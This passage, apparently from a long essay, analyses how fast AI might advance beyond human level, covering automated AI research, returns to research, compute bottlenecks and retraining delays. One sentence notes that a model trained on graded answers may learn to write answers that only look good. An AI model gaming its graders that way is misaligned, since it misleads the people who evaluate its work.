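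One kind of hardware overhang remains, because training a model takes much more computing power than running a copy. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^26 operations over 100 days to train a model with 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. Producing one token, which is a word or piece of a word, takes about two operations per parameter. At the same speed, the company's chips could then produce about 29 million tokens a second, enough for nearly 3 million copies writing ten tokens a second each. The real number would be lower, since chips usually run models less efficiently than they train them. Even so, whoever trains the first human-level system could put a very large number of copies to work as soon as training ends.

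For brain-like AGI, the hardware overhang could be far larger. Byrnes expects that enough chips will already exist to run hundreds of millions of human-level systems at human speed, because companies would have bought them for language models and each new system would need far fewer. A learner with a deeper understanding might also learn more from text already used to train language models. But if Greenblatt is right that early versions would be inefficient, they would occupy those chips while still fairly weak, leaving little of the overhang for a superintelligence.

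### The limit of learning from people

For language models, reaching human level could be easier than going beyond it, which is the opposite of Byrnes's picture of brain-like AGI. In the first and longest stage of training, a model reads human text and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Each token is an example of what a person wrote in that situation, so the model has trillions of examples of human-level work to learn from, but none of what a superintelligence would write. Byrnes agrees that existing human knowledge is a natural ceiling for language models, and that it is unclear how to get them far beyond it.

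That ceiling is well above the ability of any one person. The same model can learn from physicists, lawyers and poets, and can write in a minute what took one of them a day. Imitation alone might produce a system that matches experts in every field and has a far wider range than any one of them. But imitation offers no obvious way to become a better physicist than the best physicists whose work the system has read.

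Brain-like AGI might not avoid the problem completely. People also get most of what they know from other people, and a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that a machine that learned the way people do would slow down at around the same level for the same reason. It could still make its own discoveries, as scientists do, but much more slowly than it could read about them.

### Learning by trial and checkable reward

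Companies use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to get past the limit. The model tries a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out a solution for the model to copy, so in principle it can learn to solve problems that no person has solved.

This kind of training gives a model very little information, however. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that a model can gain up to 16 bits from each token of text early in training and about 3 bits per token for most of training. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Beren Millidge explains in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that a model trained with a checkable reward often learns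 only at the end of a long attempt whether it succeeded. At 3 bits a token, a model could learn 30,000 bits from 10,000 tokens of text, but it gets at most one bit from an attempt of the same length.

On hard problems it gets even less. If the model succeeds with probability p, the result of an attempt carries on average this many bits:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A model trained only on whether its answers are right gets, on average, 1 bit of information per attempt when it succeeds 50 per cent of the time, 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and none if it always fails. So it learns least from the problems furthest beyond its current ability. If going beyond human level means solving such problems, each gain could need many more attempts than the last.

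Still, a few bits can make a large difference. In the discussion below his post on imitative learning, Byrnes gives the example of a problem that takes twenty correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 10 per cent of the time will almost never solve it. If training raises this to 95 per cent, the model will solve the problem about 36 per cent of the time. This looks like a completely new ability, even though the model could already take every step. This may be why companies put a sizeable share of their training computation into reinforcement learning, perhaps 20 per cent according to one guess that Byrnes repeats.

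It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can also teach a model entirely new ways of solving problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems when given one try at each, but the original models solved more when given many tries, which suggests that training had mainly made good answers more frequent. A team at NVIDIA reported that longer training does produce new kinds of solution, but Byrnes suspects that these are also cases where many unlikely steps became likely. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, say that what reinforcement learning does to a model is an open question, partly because most researchers study it separately from earlier training.

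Recent results in mathematics are a stronger test than these comparisons, which used much weaker models. OpenAI's models settled the unit distance and local smoothing conjectures with no published solutions to copy, so human writing has not limited what models can do, at least in mathematics. AlphaGo Zero had already shown that a program can become superhuman without human examples, though only at a game with fixed rules.

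In July 2026, after the unit distance result, Byrnes argued that language models were still doing something much smaller than AlphaZero, which in a few days rebuilt and surpassed what Go and chess players had learned over centuries. Language models, he argued, take in the mathematics people have built and add a little to it, and mathematicians can follow the new proofs using ideas they already know. The proofs of October and November are hard to call a small addition, but they solve famous problems within existing subjects. They don't settle whether a model could do what Byrnes had in mind, which is to build a whole subject from nothing, as people built modern number theory over about two hundred years.

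Proofs are also unusually easy to check, whereas it can take years to find out whether a business strategy or teaching method has worked. A commenter on Byrnes's post argues that training on material prepared in advance will largely fail outside a few fields such as programming and mathematics, because feedback elsewhere is slow and conditions keep changing. Companies would then have to let models learn from live attempts, which are harder to run in large numbers at once.

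Developers can make up for missing rewards. According to another comment, a person can give the model hints until it solves a problem, and the developers can then train it on the solution with the hints removed. A model can also spend a long time on a problem and write its own hints. Where no program can check the answer, experts or other models can grade it. Grading can take a system somewhat beyond the best human work, because people can often recognise a better plan or essay than they could have produced. It stops working once graders can no longer tell which of two answers is better, and before that a model may learn to write answers that only look good.

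AI research lies somewhere between these cases. A program can measure within hours whether a change makes a small model learn faster. It takes much longer to find out whether the change also helps in a very large model, or whether a new line of research was worth starting.

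## What changes when AI systems do the AI research

Raising and educating an AI researcher takes more than twenty years, and the leading AI companies each employ at most a few thousand. A company with an AI system that could do the same job could run as many copies as its chips allowed. If the copies then found a way to run the system with half the computation, the company could run twice as many on the same chips, and all of them could look for the next improvement.

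This feedback is the main reason to expect faster progress after human level. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers whether it could cause a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating through better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. This could happen faster than an explosion that depended on better chips, because companies need years to design and manufacture those. But software also gets harder to improve once researchers have found the easy ideas. If that effect outweighs the feedback, progress will slow even while the number of AI researchers grows.

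### The size of the workforce

The chips used to train an AI system can then run many copies of it. In 2025 Eth and Davidson estimated that a company able to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. By the time AI systems could do all of AI research, the copies could probably do the work of millions of top human researchers. For comparison, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide were doing some kind of research on AI software in 2025, and most of them were not trying to improve the most capable systems.

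*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher estimate, but the two estimates are not independent because Eth and Davidson are among the co-authors. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million.

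Both estimates assume that a system as good as an expert will need about as much computing power to run as today's systems, but it may need far more. Reasoning models do better when they think for longer, so the first system to match experts might do so only by thinking for a very long time. Eth and Davidson give the example of a system that needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. At that speed, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

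That would be a delay rather than a permanent limit. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test. At those rates, a thousandfold saving would take about one to three years. Some of the fall came from cheaper hardware, so better software alone would take longer.

The workforce would also start to grow before AI systems could do every research task. If they could do 95 per cent of the tasks, people could concentrate on the other 5 per cent, giving each of those tasks twenty times as much human attention as before.

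### The growth equation

Eth and Davidson use a simple example to explain how adding researchers speeds up progress while harder problems slow it down. Suppose a company's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows.

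If the second doubling instead takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued forever, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Each doubling takes more work than the last in both versions, but progress accelerates only if the work grows by a smaller factor than the workforce.

The more general version is an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth:

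dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of the software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much effort researchers waste by duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number multiplies the rate by only 2^0.6, or about 1.5. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

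growth rate of A = δ L^λ / A^β

This has the same form as Bostrom's equation, with L^λ as optimisation power and A^β as recalcitrance. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as the software improves, because the denominator, A^β, keeps rising.

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, L is no longer fixed. Doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of copies, so L rises in proportion to A. Putting this into the equation gives

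growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, and call it the returns to research. It is roughly the number of times software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, progress speeds up, and if r is below 1, it slows down. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which also equals 1 when λ = β but usually differs from λ/β otherwise.

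If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(−0.1) times as long as the last, or about 7 per cent less time. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 2^0.15 times as long as the last, or about 11 per cent more time. With a fixed workforce, each doubling would take 41 per cent longer than the last in the first case and 68 per cent longer in the second.

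If the first doubling takes six months, a thousandfold improvement, which is about ten doublings, takes the following time:

| | Workforce grows with efficiency | Workforce stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | 3.7 years | 37 years |
| β = 0.75 (r = 0.8) | 8.3 years | 132 years |

In the first case, each doubling is harder than the last but finishes sooner. Each one takes about 87 per cent more researcher-years than the one before, partly because a larger workforce duplicates more work.

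A growing workforce also makes a large difference when r is below 1. In the second case progress never accelerates, yet over ten doublings it is more than four times as fast as it would be with a fixed workforce in the first case. Eth and Davidson give a similar example, with an r of 0.7 and no duplicated work. If the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in under a year, which they consider roughly comparable to the recent pace of AI progress from software, chips and spending combined. With an r of 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

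The equation also shows that Benthall's conclusion requires worse returns. Benthall assumed that recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, which makes growth linear. If software efficiency is the measure of intelligence, this means λ = 1 and β = 2, so r = 0.5.

Taken literally, the equation also predicts that progress would suddenly speed up when AI systems take over the research. If a company went from 2,000 researchers to the equivalent of 20 million, and λ were 0.6, progress would become about 250 times as fast. Eth and Davidson guess that the time for software efficiency to double would fall from about six months to one or two, a three- to sixfold speed-up. Their figure is more believable because the equation leaves out the chips and time that experiments need.

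The infinite results are not believable either, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects them. He shows that they require the time each AI system takes to produce its successor to shrink towards zero. Without that, progress could still be faster than exponential but would never become infinite.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast some kind of software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. If efficiency doubles every nine months and total effort doubles every twelve, r is about 1.3.

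In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) did this for three areas of AI, using the number of published papers to represent research effort. They did the work at Epoch AI, where an earlier study covered computer chess.

| Software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
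| Reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

According to Eth and Davidson, Epoch AI also found central r values of 1.1 for linear programming, a method of planning under constraints, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson's own best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4. This is higher than most of these figures because they also count improvements made after the first stage of training and gains in what the systems can do. They think each of these might double r, but neither adjustment is based on much data.

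For language models, the estimate of r depends heavily on how research effort is measured. Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing since late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of training language models rose about threefold. They give computing two-thirds of the weight, which puts r at about 0.96, just below 1, whereas counting papers gives them a value twice as high.

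Both measures leave out research done elsewhere. The transformer, for example, uses residual connections, which are shortcuts between layers that researchers had developed for image recognition. OpenAI has also drawn on the work of academics who aren't counted in its staff numbers. Research effort has probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so including academic effort would raise r.

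Other problems push the estimates in the opposite direction. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains credited to research may have depended on that growth. If the number of chips stopped growing, the same research might achieve less. In addition, most estimates measure how efficiently a model can be trained, but the number of copies a company can run depends on how efficiently the model runs. The two may improve at similar rates. In image recognition, OpenAI found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15.

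Forecasts of how quickly progress would accelerate also depend on these estimates. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculate that progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord takes λ to be at most 1, since researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about three years instead of 17 months, and software would have to become about a million times as efficient instead of a few hundred times.

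Software might have limited room to improve. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that efficiency could rise by a factor of between 10^6 and 10^16 after AI systems take over the research. Using this and other judgements, including a 60 per cent chance that progress accelerates at all, it estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that three or more years of progress would fit into one year, and about 20 per cent that ten or more would.

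The best-known evidence on the other side is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Chan and colleagues cite it for the finding that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed far more research labour over time to keep progressing at the same rate. This is strong evidence that β is above zero in many fields, but an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ.

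Researchers have had to work harder and harder to improve computer chips, yet Davidson estimated that the cost of computing has halved about seven times for each doubling in total research spending. For the chips used in AI, the figure was about five. Eth and Davidson warn that both figures may be too high, because manufacturing also got cheaper through practice and larger scale. Even so, hardware shows that a field can need steeply rising research effort and still have an r far above 1. In the economy as a whole, though, income per person has grown more slowly than research effort, which suggests an r below 1.

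Rising difficulty has slowed human research partly because the supply of researchers grows slowly. The number of researchers in the United States took about seventy years to grow 100-fold. According to Chan and colleagues, an automated workforce could grow that much in months or years if efficiency keeps improving at the current rate.

The available estimates can't settle whether r is above 1, and the equation may not hold when AI systems do the research. Ho and Whitfill point out that economists developed it for inputs that grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an automated workforce might grow by several orders of magnitude in a few years. They argue that experiments would help more than further analysis of old data. For instance, a company could randomly assign different computing budgets to its research teams and compare how much they discover.

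### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

The growth equation treats research labour as a quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ho and Whitfill similarly doubt that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would have much effect on the world. Walsh makes the same point about speed, borrowing the writer Vernor Vinge's idea that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.

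Ord calls the usual model an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion because it describes AI systems becoming more numerous, while Good's original argument was about machines becoming more intelligent. Ord thinks the model may give a lower bound on what could happen, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so when that helped more.

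Tadepalli separates improvements in capability from improvements in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do at all, and efficiency is how much work they do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Doing a task better counts as efficiency in this model. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve quickly enough, and very fast improvement in one cannot make up for slow improvement in the other.

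If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything up. With unlimited computing power, research output could reach at most

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here L is the output of the human researchers working alone, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. Tadepalli's main value for σ is 0.61. With that value, the ceiling on output is about six times L if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times L if it can do 90 per cent of them.

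If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more and more tasks. It gets no additional AI labour, so total research output can never exceed what its people and existing AI systems supply. Meanwhile, ideas keep getting harder to find, and progress slows.

To find out whether AI is improving fast enough in both ways, Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each. For efficiency, he combines four estimates and finds that it improves about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate by the logarithm of the second gives a return, r, of 1.07, just above the threshold.

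Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon. An AI system with a one-hour time horizon completes, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Based on how long METR's test tasks take people, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs humans. Just under half of the growth in time horizons came from better software rather than more computing power. These figures give a return of 3.45 for capability, well above 1.

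All the inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges:

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. A firmer result is that efficiency is the tighter limit in 80 per cent of draws. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency improvement accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. An explosion occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of rates of improvement and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

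The four estimates he combines differ widely. One, based on the falling price of running models that score equally well on a science test, implies about a 3.2-fold improvement a year. Another, from Gundlach and colleagues, counts only innovations that help equally at every scale and implies about 9 per cent a year. The first alone would make r about 1.4, and the second alone about 0.1. If Ho and colleagues are right that each year's improvement in algorithms is equivalent to having six times the computing power, r would be about 2.1.

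The model does not fit human-level AI very well, because it assumes that some tasks always remain for people. A system that could do nearly all skilled intellectual work could presumably do nearly all AI research too, so the ceiling set by human tasks would almost disappear. The main question would then be the one about efficiency, where the answer is less clear-cut. The model also makes little allowance for AI systems that choose research directions much better than any person. It counts this only as doing an existing task more efficiently, though Tadepalli acknowledges that in other forecasts such systems play a large part in an explosion.

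### Shrinking gains and exhausted ideas

Walsh expects AI to surpass people but doubts that runaway progress will follow. Like Chalmers, he observes that if each gain is half the previous one, a system could improve itself forever without passing a certain limit. In Walsh's example, that limit is twice the system's original intelligence.

This is a more pessimistic assumption than an r below 1, which makes each doubling slower than the last but never stops the doublings, whereas Walsh's series has no second doubling. It would fit software already close to a fixed limit, as draughts programs were when they approached perfect play. Eth and Davidson agree that r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the best that a given set of chips can do, but they see no reason for this limit to lie just above human level. The first systems to automate AI research will probably need far more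 computation to train than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that much better learning methods are possible.

Walsh also argues that being good at a task is different from being good at improving how one learns. People can get better at particular skills, but they find it very hard to become better learners in general. In 2016 he could add that deep learning had transformed speech recognition, but people had still made every advance in deep learning methods. This is a good objection to the idea that any capable system will automatically improve itself. It applies less to systems that companies train specifically to do AI research, and Chan and colleagues report that these now carry out major parts of that work.

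Walsh also argues that research problems could get harder faster than AI improves. He quotes Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who argued that the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. Allen called this a "complexity brake". In the growth equation, it would appear as a large β. The estimates of r therefore already account for it in past research, but they cannot show whether β will increase later.

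The philosopher David Thorstad combines several such objections in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that sustained, accelerating growth in machine intelligence is an extraordinary claim that needs much better support than its defenders have given. He also argues that good ideas get harder to find, that a single slow part of the process can hold back the rest, that physical resources are limited, and that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance.

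Thorstad is right about how much evidence such a claim needs, and an estimate of r that could easily be 0.5 or 2 is not enough. The argument about steady gains is harder to assess, because it depends on the scale. Chess programs needed roughly ten times as much search for every 285 Elo points. This looks like a poor return on a logarithmic scale such as Elo, where every 400 points multiplies a player's expected ratio of points won to points lost by ten. The same record therefore shows steady growth in Elo and exponential growth in that ratio. For AI research, the relevant scale is how much more research a better system gets done, which chess ratings don't measure.

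A different objection is that human researchers will have used up the easy ideas in getting AI to human level. The first human-level AI would then make no further progress, because the remaining ideas would be too hard for a system only as good as those researchers.

The usual reply is that this requires AI to match human researchers at the same point where human researchers can no longer make progress. There is no obvious reason for these two points to coincide, and in chess they were far apart. When programs overtook the world champion, ordinary programmers still had plenty of ideas for improving them, and the programs' ratings rose for decades afterwards.

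The thresholds are partly related, because the remaining ideas will be ones that human researchers have so far failed to find. But if people are still improving AI quickly when it reaches their level, then researchers of that ability can still find improvements, and copies of the new system could start on those. The objection succeeds only if human progress nearly stops just as AI reaches human level.

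A milder and more plausible version of the objection is that the returns to research could decline gradually and fall below 1 before AI systems take over the research, even though many improvements remained. Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion is more likely the sooner AI can do all of AI research, because the returns will have had less time to fall.

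## What could hold progress back after human level

In the growth equation, researchers are the only input to research. AI research also needs chips for experiments, and time and data to train each new model. A company can't get more of these just by running more copies of an AI researcher. Human researchers needed them too, so these limits do not by themselves make later steps slower than earlier ones. The limits matter more after human level only if they get tighter, for example because research labour suddenly grows much faster than the supply of chips.

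### Computing power for experiments

Suppose a company's 100 researchers have 100 ideas a month, and its chips can test 100 ideas a month. If nobody can tell a good idea from a bad one without a test, hiring another 900 researchers adds nothing. Economists would call the researchers and the chips perfect complements. If the researchers could work out what a test would show without running it, more of them would be as useful as more chips, and the two would be substitutes. Real research lies somewhere in between. With more people, a company could choose its tests more carefully, make them smaller and stop the hopeless ones early.

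A standard formula covers the whole range:

speed of progress = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is computing power and L is research labour, both set to 1 today, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is below 0, the two are complements, and no amount of labour can raise the speed above 2^(−1/ρ) while C is fixed. Researchers often instead report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes.

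| σ | ρ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | just under 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 32 | no limit |

According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI, for example, cites an elasticity of 0.7 in US manufacturing, which would limit AI progress to about six times its present speed. That speed would not last, because ideas keep getting harder to find. If β in the growth equation is 0.75, progress would return to today's pace once software was about ten times as efficient.

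AI research may not resemble manufacturing. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour from how AI companies respond to prices. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the more a company shifts towards computing in response, the more easily the two must substitute for each other. Using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they found an elasticity of 2.58, which makes computing and labour strong substitutes.

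They then assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs. Such experiments became more expensive as models grew, even though computing got cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which experiments and labour would be perfect complements.

The data are too weak to show which result is right. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead cites an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs took 10 per cent. The two estimates may use different definitions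 of research. The estimated elasticities would be the same with any fixed ratio, but they could change a lot if the ratio shifted over the years. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive and recommends that companies publish what they spend on experiments.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, if computing and labour are complements, a software intelligence explosion requires that progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which they find implausible. A milder assumption also makes an explosion much less likely. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* considers an elasticity of 1, with computing responsible for two-thirds of research output. If the stock of chips is fixed, only the remaining third can feed back into faster research, so the returns fall to about a third of their original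 value. The estimate of 0.96 based on OpenAI's spending becomes 0.32, and even the estimate of 1.89 based on published papers becomes 0.63. Tadepalli's model leaves out computing for experiments, so his finding that 49 per cent of draws produce an explosion does not account for this limit.

Forethought gives several reasons to think the limit is looser than manufacturing data suggest. The best one is that a company needs experiments rather than computing itself, and doubling software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This does not help if experiments must grow with the largest models. But over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer experiments near the largest scale, yet algorithms kept improving. That is good evidence against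 a strict limit, although leading companies may have made up for part of the shortage by taking a larger share of the chips.

The manufacturing estimates also describe the effect of adding workers to a factory, usually changing the ratio of labour to equipment by about a factor of two. They don't cover cleverer workers or a workforce a thousand times as large. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would slow an explosion mainly in its later stages. It estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software could become 100,000 times as efficient within a year on existing chips.

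All these figures assume that labour and computing are about equally scarce today. Extra labour will help less than the table suggests if researchers are already waiting for chips, and more if companies have more chips than their staff can use well.

AI researchers have always competed for computing power, but lately the supply of chips has kept up with their numbers. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. An automated workforce might be a thousand times as large as the human one from the start, with no matching jump in the number of chips. So I expect computing power to limit research considerably more after human level. This could take away most of the benefit of having millions of researchers, but progress would become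 slower than before only if ideas also got harder to find faster than chips and software improved.

### The time each generation takes

Many models of an intelligence explosion have a vertical asymptote, meaning that they predict infinite ability at a finite date. Ord shows that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous, whereas each AI system takes time to help produce its successor. If this generation time can never be shorter than a month, there are at most twelve generations in a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the total gain over the year is also finite, however large.

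Ord proves that a vertical asymptote requires ability to grow without limit over infinitely many generations, and the generation times to add up to a finite total. If the generations take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, infinitely many of them fit into one year, so ability becomes infinite by the end of it even if each generation adds only a single point. If they instead take 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year and so on, their total length has no limit, and there is no asymptote however large the gains become. Generation time therefore has to approach zero quickly enough to keep the total finite.

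This rules out less than it might seem to, because progress can be extremely fast with a fixed generation time. If each generation takes three months, software would improve by these factors:

| Gain from each generation | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 16 | 256 |
| Tenfold | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Twofold, then fourfold, then eightfold, and so on | 1,024 | about 69 billion |

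The last row belongs to a class of growth that Ord thinks other researchers have neglected. It is faster than any exponential, because the growth rate keeps rising, but it never becomes infinite in a finite time. A number squared every year grows this way, from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million.

In the usual continuous models, growth that is faster than exponential but has no vertical asymptote is rare. The equation dA/dt = A log A produces it, and could describe A researchers who each become slightly more productive as their number grows. Once generation time has a minimum, such growth is the normal result whenever the proportional gains keep getting larger. Rising growth rates are therefore not a sign that an asymptote is coming. If an AI system improved on some measure by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the one after, and so on for a year, it would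 end up about 310 times as good by that measure without approaching an asymptote.

Ord expects a minimum because different kinds of improvement take very different amounts of time. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. Better training methods take months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The quickest improvements cover only a small part of what makes a system good at AI research, so they would soon run out if nothing else changed.

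This leads Ord to describe a possible explosion in phases. Progress starts out exponential, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and growth accelerates. When they can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off as the systems approach some ceiling. The chips, the data or the type of algorithm that the process started with could set that ceiling below the best possible intelligence.

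Ord's result does little to settle how long the step from human level to superintelligence would take, because hardly anyone expected infinite ability. If AI systems made research ten times as fast and it never accelerated further, a decade of progress would still take only a year. Generation time also limited AI before human level, when people did all the work and generations were longer. A minimum generation time can stop progress from accelerating, but it is no reason for a new generation to take longer than it does now.

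### Retraining, chips and physical experiments

Training is probably the longest fixed delay in software research. Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs can take three months or more. A company that had to train every generation from scratch for 100 days could complete only three or four generations a year, even if its AI researchers designed each one in an afternoon.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the effect of this delay. If training initially takes 100 days, an explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and it lasts more than ten months unless the other assumptions are very extreme. If training initially takes 30 days, the explosion takes about twice as long and lasts more than seven months. These delays rule out superintelligence within a week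 by this route but still allow it within a year or two.

Companies can shorten the wait by improving a model they have already trained, as they now do between major releases, or by using better algorithms to shorten the training run. If training becomes twice as efficient, a run that took 100 days can produce an equally good model in 50. But a company that uses the whole gain to save time doesn't get a better model. To halve the time and also double the effective compute behind the model, it needs a fourfold gain in efficiency.

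Hardware progress takes longer than software progress. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* distinguishes designing better chips from producing more of them. AI systems could speed up design considerably, since it is mostly intellectual work, but production requires factories and specialised machines that take years to build. If the stock of chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it takes about two years to grow tenfold. That is fast compared with most industries, but much slower than software might improve. Waiting for hardware was also a large part of why AI took so long to approach human level, but the industry now produces far more computing power each year than it did then.

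Physical experiments are the hardest to speed up. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, notes that chemical reactions can't be rushed, and that nobody can simulate a new organism or the weather accurately for long. An AI system might propose a new theory in seconds, but testing it could take months.

In their 2011 article, Loosemore and Goertzel reply that companies complain about a shortage of good scientists, not about natural processes being too slow. They argue that if the world had twice as many scientists, some would surely find quicker ways to run experiments. An AI system might learn from a clever small experiment what researchers now learn by waiting for a silicon crystal to grow. It would be a strange coincidence if science had run out of talent at the same time as experiments reached their maximum speed.

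This is a good reason to expect some acceleration, but it doesn't show how much. Even if a shortage of scientists limits progress today, experiments could become the main constraint as soon as there are five times as many. The limit also varies by field. AI research takes place mostly on computers, so AI systems could become superhuman at it well before they had gathered the evidence to be equally far ahead in biology.

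### Data above human level

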